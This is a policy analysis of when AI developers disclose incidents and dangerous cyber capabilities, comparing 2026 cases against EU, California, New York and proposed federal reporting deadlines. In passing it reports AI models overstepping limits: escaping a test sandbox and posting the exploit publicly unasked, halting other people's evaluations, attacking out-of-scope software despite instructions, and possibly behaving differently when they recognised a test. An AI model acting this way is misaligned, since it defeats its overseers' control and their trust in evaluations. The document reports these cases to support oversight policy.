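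For Anthropic's three organisations, the effect of a five-day deadline depends on when the company learned of the events, which the table does not show. If it learned of them on 23 July, the deadline would have brought disclosure forward by two days at most. If it had known since the end of April, it would have had to report by 5 May, 86 days before the public heard. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may mean that it had only recently looked through its records, but the timing alone does not prove this.

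Google's case has the same problem. Confirmation came at least three months after the event, but nobody can say how much a deadline would have shortened that delay without knowing when Google's staff found out. Companies could settle such questions by including in each disclosure the date they learned of the incident.

Another Anthropic case, with clearer dates, suggests that detection is often the slower step. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even a deadline of 24 hours after detection would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week or two.

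The wiki case gives more support to deadlines. Outside researchers found the agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters established that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Infobae cites an Ars Technica report that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some incident notices. A binding deadline could have shortened these delays if its definition of an incident covered the events.

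Starting the period when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it a reason to monitor its agents less, since its obligations then begin later. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to watch outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for signs of incidents and to tell other people how to report them. Signatories also record relevant information in advance, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices a problem. The American guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with. Regular searches of such logs would have been more likely than a shorter reporting period to find the Medicare or Philadelphia incidents early.

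Someone must also be able to check a company's claim about when it learned of an incident. Employees are well placed to do this if they can speak safely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by the American think tank CSIS, finds that most of the rules protect whistleblowers but that New York's RAISE Act does not. New York will have the shorter general deadline of the two states, but it will lack this way of verifying when the reporting period began.

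### The Commission's questions about incidents

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about incidents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had since changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

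By then, 108 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Virkkunen said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her account fits the dates above. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident cannot produce a report on one the company has missed, and the regulator may not know that a report is missing.

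Three months after gaining enforcement powers, the regulator lacked a figure as basic as the number of incidents. The Code may contribute to this because it lets a company combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period, and it excludes near misses and events without serious harm. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that companies always have to report any incident, which is broader than the Code's requirement.

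The companies may also dispute whether the Act covers these events. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. As The Next Web points out, Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI could argue that an internal research model was not. On that view, OpenAI's private notice to the Commission in July was voluntary, and the company could choose not to report the next attack by an unreleased model without missing a deadline. Virkkunen said the Commission always starts with information requests and could go on to open formal investigations.

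## Two disclosures of cyber capability in 2026, date by date

Developers sometimes disclose a dangerous capability before an incident reveals it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and gave the model only to selected defenders. In August, OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. No law required Anthropic to restrict its model or OpenAI to speak so soon. But staff were already using each model when its developer made the announcement, so outsiders heard too late to influence the start of internal use.

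### Claude Mythos Preview

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version, after a 24-hour review |
| No firm date | Anthropic discovers the cyber capability |
| No firm date, some weeks before 7 April | The first partners get access |
| No firm date, before 7 April | Government organisations test the model, and Anthropic discusses it with American officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders |
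| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| No firm date | European Commission officials first discuss the model with Anthropic |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to the programme |
| June, by the 25th | Anthropic releases a successor in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access to newer models for security professionals |

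The most important missing date is when Anthropic discovered the cyber capability. On 7 April, Anthropic said it had spent the past few weeks using the model to find thousands of flaws, and that many partners had been using it for "several weeks". If "several" means at least three, Anthropic knew by 17 March, 21 days after staff got the model. It may have known earlier, because results during training had already worried it enough to hold the review.

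The review did not prevent the model from causing problems in internal use before the public knew it existed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher's simulated user told an early version to break out of a closed computer and send a message. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of the escape to obscure public websites. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped other people's as well.

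Some outside testers knew more than the public did. An early version of the model completed one tester's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert over 10 hours, but it failed on a simulated industrial network. European officials seem to have had less information, because the Commission did not get access to the model in the four or five meetings with Anthropic that The Decoder reported.

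Anthropic chose to restrict the release and says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. It monitored partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block their requests, so that defenders could do work that a normal product would not allow.

### How long the head start lasted

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10, and AISI described it as the second model to finish one of its multi-step simulations. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

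On this exercise, OpenAI had matched the April version of Mythos Preview by the time it released GPT-5.5. By that measure, Anthropic's head start lasted 16 days from its announcement, or 58 days from the start of internal use. A partner that got the model three weeks before the announcement would have had a 37-day head start.

The May result may mean that Anthropic had moved ahead again, but ten attempts are too few to be confident. If the newer version and GPT-5.5 each had about a 50% chance of succeeding on any attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

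Attackers probably did not catch up as quickly, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and open-weight models still lagged in July. Anthropic made its own wider release in June, between 55 and 79 days after the April announcement, depending on the day. It offered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model.

Future head starts could be shorter. In May, AISI could not tell whether the unexpectedly large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a single jump or the start of faster progress, according to Help Net Security. The models that followed that year make a single jump look less likely.

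### What defenders found and fixed

By the day of the announcement, maintainers had patched some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that people use to run firewalls. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. There is no firm figure for how many of these they had fixed, but one partner, Mozilla, fixed 271 in Firefox.

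The figures for open-source software are better. By 22 May, 29 days after GPT-5.5 became available, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Most of these flaws were therefore still unpatched when the head start over OpenAI ended, although many maintainers may have learned of them only recently.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits helped partners search their code, and perhaps write patches, but human reviewers and volunteer maintainers worked more slowly. More money for them might have produced more patches by May, even if Anthropic had found fewer flaws.

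Anthropic added 150 organisations to the programme on 2 June, 40 days after GPT-5.5 came out. They joined too late to prepare for GPT-5.5 before its release, but they could still prepare for stronger models and for open-weight ones.

### GPT-6 Astra

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| No firm date, by about 2 August | OpenAI begins using Astra internally |
| Early August, no firm date | Tests show a large gain in cyber capability |
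| Night of 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level |
| 7 August | OpenAI tells the public and pauses some internal work with Astra |
| No firm date | British, American and European authorities first learn of the capability |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a staged release and publishes the system card |
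| 28 September | UK AISI publishes findings on unauthorised attacks |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes results from its hardest simulated network |

The date of Astra's first internal use is unknown, but OpenAI had already used the model for mathematics. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), the company had announced the previous Sunday that Astra had solved 10 long-running problems. The public therefore knew that the model existed before hearing about its cyber capabilities.

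OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company reached its provisional conclusion. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had seen signs of this level of capability in tests of Astra over "the past few days". It disclosed them before it had finished testing or knew whether Astra met the definition.

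The statement contained no test scores and named no vulnerable software. A bank could use it to justify faster updates or more security staff, but it lacked the detail a browser maker would need to fix a particular flaw. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI responded to this conclusion by immediately pausing work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and extending monitoring to every use in which the model could operate tools. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

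OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back larger runs for longer, so not all of the August delays were a response to Astra's test results.

On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical. The company's experts had tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it had found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said it was reporting flaws found in its tests to the software's maintainers.

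Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, reached a somewhat different result. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular's report, lists no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two teams used different targets, so both results could be right. If OpenAI had waited for Irregular to confirm that Astra could defeat the best-protected systems, it might not have issued a warning.

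The release on 3 September was also gradual. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it began with a select group and customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, with broad availability to follow. There is no firm date for the start of that stage. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

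The tier greatly affected what a user could get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code demonstrating an exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers therefore got much less help with exploits, as did defenders who had not yet been able to join Daybreak Blue.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI tested Astra before release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. In AISI's September findings, Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the permitted scope of a simulated security test in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI clarified the instructions.

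OpenAI had given a more reassuring account on 1 September. In its test of whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add limitations. AISI's result suggests that Astra had learned to behave well in the kind of situation OpenAI tested, but not in every situation. AISI acknowledged that the model may instead have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

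AISI published its findings 25 days after customers began getting access to Astra. It had tested the model earlier. The system card includes AISI's work on whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but AISI had too little time to finish that work. The public therefore had to judge the release mainly on OpenAI's evidence. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew of AISI's findings on unauthorised attacks when it approved the release.

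The December results came 89 days after release. AISI had built a simulated network with stronger protections than the one it used in April and no deliberately planted way to break in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

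The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, no security team responded to the attacks, and the network was simpler than most real ones. The results are a reason to expect stronger attacks, but they do not show that either model could reliably break into a well-run company.

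The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to advise organisations to repair flaws within hours and disconnect old systems they cannot protect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Its deputy technology chief acknowledged that the advice was not new. Organisations could have started following it in August, when OpenAI gave its warning, though AISI's results gave them a stronger argument for funding the work.

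### The actual dates and the legal deadlines

This section compares the disclosures with the law on the assumption that Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the EU market on 7 April and OpenAI placed Astra on it on 3 September. The assumption is uncertain for Mythos Preview. The 11 launch partners that Anthropic named are American, although several have large operations in Europe, and the announcement did not name the more than 40 other organisations with access. In April, the Commission had no power to enforce the rules.

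Under the Code of Practice, a full Model Report would then have been due by 28 April for Mythos Preview and 24 September for Astra at the latest. California would have required a public transparency report by 7 April and 3 September respectively. If both companies sent California their summaries of internal risks at the end of each quarter, the first summaries after these discoveries would have been due on 31 March and 30 September.

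The table counts the days from each disclosure to the first exposure. Staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February and Astra by about 2 August. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so the table dates misuse by customers from the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. For Astra, that date is 3 September. The last column gives the slack for defenders who need 90 days, assuming someone warns them on the day of disclosure.

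| Disclosure | Date | Days before theft or internal use (at most) | Days before misuse by customers | Slack against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | | | | |
| California's summary of internal risks | 31 March | −35 | 23 | −67 |
| Announcement and system card | 7 April | −42 | 16 | −74 |
| Latest full EU report | 28 April | −63 | −5 | −95 |
| **Astra** | | | | |
| OpenAI's warning | 7 August | −5 | 27 | −63 |
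| Latest California transparency report | 3 September | −32 | 0 | −90 |
| Latest full EU report | 24 September | −53 | −21 | −111 |
| California's summary of internal risks | 30 September | −59 | −27 | −117 |

The figures for theft are upper limits because the weights of both models existed before staff began using them. The time needed to improve security reduces the slack further. With Astra, many tasks still did not meet OpenAI's new standard 11 days after the warning, so the slack against risks from internal use was at best about −16 days. OpenAI could pause those tasks to limit the damage, but outsiders could not.

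The early California date for Mythos Preview is less useful than it looks because the confidential summary had to cover only catastrophic risks from internal use. Anthropic could have complied without mentioning that the model found flaws in other people's software.

If Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for real security work by 17 March, California could argue that Anthropic had already deployed the model and owed a public report that day, 21 days before the system card appeared. If the partners were mainly evaluating the model, no report was due. The law may therefore discourage a company from giving defenders early access to a model it wants to keep secret a little longer.

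### What the companies added to the legal minimum

OpenAI's warning gave the public 27 days' notice of Astra's release. That was long enough for a company that needed two weeks to tighten its update schedule, but 63 days too short for one that needed 90 days. Regulators could also use the warning to decide what to ask about. The European Commission had gained the power to demand information five days before the warning, so it could have requested Astra's test results 48 days before the full Model Report was due. The Commission sent OpenAI an information request within weeks, but it is unclear whether the request covered Astra.

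The restricted release of Mythos Preview probably helped defenders more than the date of the announcement did. Anthropic would still have met California's deadline if it had published the same system card and sold the model to everyone that day. Defenders who needed 90 days would then have had a slack of −90 days. By restricting the model, Anthropic improved this to −74 days against users of GPT-5.5, and to between −35 and −11 days against users of its own June models. Partners with early access could also start repairs before the announcement.

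It is hard to tell how much harm either decision prevented. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release has several possible explanations, and nobody can know what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been on general sale in April. The flaws that partners repaired are better evidence of a benefit, though attackers might never have exploited some of them.

Both examples also come from companies that chose to disclose, and those companies supplied most of the dates. A developer that discovered a similar capability and said nothing would be missing from this comparison. The cases provide little evidence about biology, where there may be no equivalent of sending a software maintainer a flaw to patch.

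If Anthropic and OpenAI had kept both models for internal use, most of the legal deadlines in the table might never have applied, although the risks from theft and internal use had already begun.

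## Which event should start the clock

A law could require developers to report a dangerous capability when it is discovered, when internal deployment starts, a set period before release, at release, or on fixed dates. The table applies each rule to the earlier example, in which testers discover a capability on 1 July, staff start using the model on 15 July and customers get it on 1 September.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due | If the company postpones release to 1 November | If it never releases the model |
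|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July |
| Start of internal deployment | 15 July | 15 July | 15 July |
| 30 days before release | 2 August | 2 October | Never |
| Release | 1 September | 1 November | Never |
| End of each quarter | 30 September | 30 September | 30 September |

The earliest dates in the table are the hardest to enforce, because outsiders can see when a company launches a product but not when its testers first had evidence of a capability.

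### Reporting at release

Companies already test their models and write system cards before a launch, so legislators can add a reporting duty to that work. The report describes the version customers will use, and a company that cannot launch without it has a strong reason to finish it.

Requiring a report before each launch also encourages rushed work. The weeks before a launch are busy, and managers press staff to finish anything that could delay it. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to write a hurried report. If the report were due at the end of a quarter instead, no launch would depend on it, so an extra week of checking would do the company little harm. But the company might then neglect the report altogether, so a calendar deadline needs penalties.

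A release deadline also doesn't cover models that the company keeps to itself. This matters most if those models are far ahead of the public ones, perhaps because the company has become more secretive or because AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders would then learn little from the latest system card about what the company could do.

Deadlines tied to release can also affect how a company's staff think about risk. If every check leads up to a launch, they may come to treat earlier use of the model as safe, even if they know that someone could steal it or that it could cause harm internally.

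The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) raised another problem in its response to a California working group's March 2025 draft report. Developers increasingly release small updates to existing models. A single update may not seem important enough for a new system card, but several together can change a model's capabilities considerably. CDT suggested updating reports at regular intervals as well as publishing them with major releases. This would keep the advantages of system cards, which give customers the description they need when they get the product.

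### Reporting before release

A report that arrives some weeks before a model's release gives the recipient a chance to influence the release. Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, the Department of Energy would have to test the most advanced models before developers could sell them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Testers would look for "scheming behavior" and the potential for use as a weapon, among other dangers. If they found a way around a model's safeguards, the developer could fix the flaw before any customer had access.

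However, a waiting period can leave the public further behind the company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The post mainly concerns the risk that AI systems will take power from people or help a small group do so. If a company uses a model with harmful goals to build its successor, the successor may inherit those goals. By the time a regulator tests the successor before release, the successor may be able to hide them, and the company may already depend on it. The regulator would have a better chance of preventing the harm if it acted before the company used the first model for research.

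While a company uses a new model internally, people outside can learn only from older ones. If the company finishes a better model every three months but holds each one for a six-month review, its staff will be using a model two generations ahead of the public's. The post even suggests that developers should publicly release a model that can nearly automate AI research before using it for that research themselves.

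The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, because criminals also have to wait. It describes the effect over the next one to five years as uncertain, since public access also helps defenders. It also concedes that rivals could use a released model to speed up their own AI research, which may be the biggest drawback of early release. These concessions matter especially for cyber security, where the restricted release of Mythos Preview gave partners time to fix flaws.

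A developer can also narrow the gap in knowledge by telling people about a capability without giving them access to it, as OpenAI did with Astra. The post's argument against this would be that people understand a model much better when they can use it, and that limited releases to selected partners lose most of this benefit. This is probably true of the general public, but less true of a browser maker, which can repair a flaw from a good description of it.

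### Quarterly reports and the pace of progress

With a fixed calendar, developers keep publishing reports even when launches slip. But staff may use a new model for months before a report covers it, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports. Until then, readers have to judge the new model's safety from tests of an older one.

This works if progress is slow and continuous, and if a company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training over the next several months, ideally six. A report on today's model would then still be a fair guide to whether the safeguards are adequate for the next one.

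Suppose companies report every quarter and have 30 days to write each report. The report for the quarter ending on 31 March appears on 30 April, and the next is due on 30 July. On 29 July, readers' newest information is 120 days old. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a company whose April report described a model capable of 12-hour tasks may by then have one capable of 24-hour tasks.

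| Reporting schedule | Greatest age of the newest information | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in task length, doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, with 10 days to write | About 1.3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Quarterly, published at once | 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Quarterly, with a month to write | 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| Every six months, with a month to write | 7 months | 3.4 times | 11.3 times |

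A four-month doubling is slightly faster than UK AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks in February 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives doubling times of five months for cyber security and seven months for software development. But recent models have exceeded AISI's projections. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a reason to consider the two-month column. However, METR measured benchmark scores rather than task length, and AISI's estimate may already include some of the acceleration.

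If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a six-month safety margin covers models that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as today's. With a quarterly report that takes a month to write, four months of that margin would pass before readers got new information, leaving two months to strengthen the safeguards. If task length started doubling every two months, the same margin would last only three months, and the models could exceed what the safeguards were designed for a month before the next report.

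Progress in 2026 was also less continuous than these averages show. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of UK AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra, released the same year, did so in every run that finished. Such a jump can occur even if the model's skill at each step improves gradually. In a 32-step attack with independent steps and no retries, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it will complete the attack about 52% of the time. A quarterly report based on the first model could rate the risk as small, which would be badly wrong for the second.

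New models may also arrive more often than reports. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay, estimates that the interval between new models fell from between six and nine months to three or four months after developers learned to train models to reason. It predicts that automated AI research will bring a similar acceleration, with noticeably better models every month or two, and describes this as the cautious forecast. At that pace, a company could build and replace a model between two quarterly reports.

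Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. In the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute treats this as a sign that much faster progress is close. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have used models to help build their successors for years, and that experiments in which models train other models have brought only minor improvements. Quarterly reports with a good margin could work for some time if Thickstun is right, but they would soon be out of date if progress speeds up as Aguirre expects, and regulators would then need a separate rule for sudden changes.

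Legislators could also require a company to include an unreleased model in its next report if that model is clearly more capable than its public ones and staff have used it for longer than a set period. To protect launch plans, they could allow a delay of a few months. But adding three months to a quarterly schedule with a month for writing would make the newest information up to seven months old, which exceeds the six-month margin.

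### Reporting when internal use begins

A deadline at the start of internal deployment would come when the risks from internal use begin, and it would cover models that the company never sells. A regulator can influence the first weeks of use only if the deadline falls before staff get access.

A deadline that starts when a company first uses a model internally could make rushed work even more common, because companies start using new models more often than they launch products. The starting date can also be hard to define, since ten researchers may try an unfinished model in March and a thousand engineers may get a better version in May. Companies would also resist disclosing each model months before its launch, since rivals could learn their plans.

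A short confidential notice to a regulator would avoid much of this difficulty. The developer could say that wide internal use is about to begin, attach whatever test results it has, and supply a fuller analysis in the next quarterly report. The law could require a notice only for models much more capable than the developer's previous best, and define wide use by the number of staff using the model or by its access to important company systems. Some companies would stay just below any such limit, but use by a thousand people is harder to hide than an ambiguous test result.

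### Reporting at discovery

No one can describe a model's actual capability before it is discovered, so reporting it immediately on discovery leaves the most time to respond. But a disclosure rule triggered by discovery can also go wrong in more ways than one triggered by any other event.

The first difficulty is knowing when a threshold has been crossed. Companies' current thresholds are often too broad to settle this, and nobody can list in advance every capability that will matter. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, and with a range that wide, a developer could argue for a long time that it had not yet discovered anything. A rule could instead name observable results, such as a model completing a particular simulated attack without help. For incidents, *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that the reporting period should also start when a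 developer has facts that would lead it to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Applying the same standard to capabilities would prevent a company from waiting until it was certain.

Earlier reports will include more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of its models, five of which are dangerous. Its quick test catches 95% of the dangerous versions but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag about five dangerous versions and nine or ten harmless ones, so roughly two reports in three would be false alarms. That is tolerable if the regulator responds by asking for another test, but it would be far too disruptive if each report stopped the company's work. The law should therefore separate the first notice from any decision to restrict a model.

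Reports can also leak, and an early one may reveal a company's plans or help thieves identify which model is worth stealing. To reduce these risks, a developer can leave out training methods and exact exploits, and send the report to a few officials over a secure channel. These precautions make the report less useful to outside defenders, who would need a separate warning about the flaws that affect them.

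A developer can also avoid a discovery deadline by not looking for dangerous capabilities. The more dangerous a capability is, the more delay, extra safeguards and bad publicity its discovery may bring the company. CDT warned that these consequences would give developers stronger reasons to abandon voluntary transparency as their models improved. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, CDT's Miranda Bogen told Mother Jones that the risks would remain unless new rules changed companies' incentives over what they test and fix.

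A law that requires developers to report what they find also needs to require them to test. Legislators could require tests after set increases in training compute, before wide internal use, and every few months afterward. CDT argues that developers will skip fewer tests if they have to disclose publicly which ones they skipped. Officials could also inspect test records, which can reveal that a developer never ran a test, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Testing a model directly can reveal that it crossed a threshold and the developer did not respond.

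Inspectors might still miss a test that staff ran badly on purpose, but employees would probably know about it. Anthropic wants the law to require anonymous internal channels for reporting, ban retaliation against people who report to the government in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. These protections should cover staff who think a test was too weak, even if they can't show that the model is dangerous.

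Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer, a critic, says that disclosure rules can backfire, produce little useful information and lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, replies that a well-designed reporting system lowers this risk because companies can use it to show that they acted reasonably. A law could support this by barring the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company. It should not protect the conduct described in the report, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless decision by reporting it.

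### A reporting scheme from 2024

A government agency, a rival company and an outside expert need different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides this information into three categories.

| Category | What developers report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, compute, data, training methods, present and expected uses | Government |
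| Risks and harms | Test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security, staff and customer screening, and cases in which procedures failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

Under this scheme, only the government learns the most commercially sensitive details. Other developers receive information about risks and safeguards, but only if they contribute their own. If one company finds that its model can help make a pathogen, a rival that takes part could check its own models for the same ability, while one that refuses would not be warned.

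Independent experts in universities and civil society also advise both sides on what developers should report. Officials who receive a report can consult specialists, ask for more detail, order or run further tests, and recommend changes to standards. Some information fits more than one category. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions could be both a safeguard and a trade secret. Kolt and colleagues do not define an exact boundary between the categories.

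Because the scheme includes upcoming training runs, the government could learn of a model before its weights existed, as under the EU's notification rule, but in much more detail. However, sharing dangerous results with every participating developer may encourage some to train for the same skill as a rival's model, so companies might need to share the test and the safeguard without the method that produced the capability.

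### Federal proposals in 2026

Several groups in the United States proposed new reporting rules in 2026. Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress, based on the framework it published in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its proposal in August. In the House of Representatives, Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic has not published the text of its draft, so the details of it below come from press reports and a law firm's summary.

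| Proposal | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | An outside evaluator completes an assessment and finds an imminent risk | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | End of each quarter | Not specified | Federal government, in confidence |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A material change in the automation of AI research | 4 business days | Federal government, in confidence |
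| AI Incident Reporting Act | The developer learns of a listed incident | 7 days | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Federal government |

The 72-hour reporting period in Anthropic's draft bill starts when the evaluator finishes its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If an evaluator started work on 1 July, saw strong evidence on 3 July and finished on 31 July, the report would be due on 3 August. The evaluator could warn the government sooner but would not have to. Since evaluators would assess companies only periodically, a model might also be in use for some time before anyone examined it.

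The threshold for the risks that evaluators have to report appears to be very high. The government could seek to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's SB 53, which is over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or loss of control. A model that gave defenders good reason to start repairs might not meet that test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on this scale.

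Anthropic's framework requires public risk reports at least every six months, covering any much riskier internal models. It says more frequent reports may become necessary if progress accelerates. It also requires a system card when a company releases a significantly more capable model for "general access". A limited release like that of Mythos Preview would apparently not trigger this duty, but would probably trigger California's.

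The bill would also replace state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If it kept the framework's 15-day limit for reporting incidents, companies would have much longer than the 72 hours New York will allow from January. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, an arrangement Truthout considers a conflict of interest. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

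A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closer to solving the problem of outdated quarterly reports. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file quarterly figures on how far AI has automated their research and how well people oversee it. If those figures changed materially on 1 July 2026, the developer would have to file again by 8 July, allowing for the Independence Day holiday. Officials would learn of a sudden acceleration almost three months before the end-of-quarter report.

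The four-day rule would not cover a sudden gain in a model's biology or cybersecurity capabilities. For such gains, each developer would state in its safety framework when it would notify the government. Federal standards would set a minimum for the framework, so officials could reject a plan to notify them only at release. The proposal also applies its safety standards to internal deployment.

Moran's bill comes closest of these proposals to a general discovery trigger. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a statement from his office, says developers would report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary of the bill, says developers would have seven days to report after learning of an incident, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation and a separate offence for each further day. It also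 says the bill would protect reports from public disclosure. In the worked calendar, a developer would have to report a capability on the bill's list by 8 July, 55 days before release. But penalizing developers for failing to report what they know can give them a reason to avoid finding out, so the bill would work better with compulsory tests.

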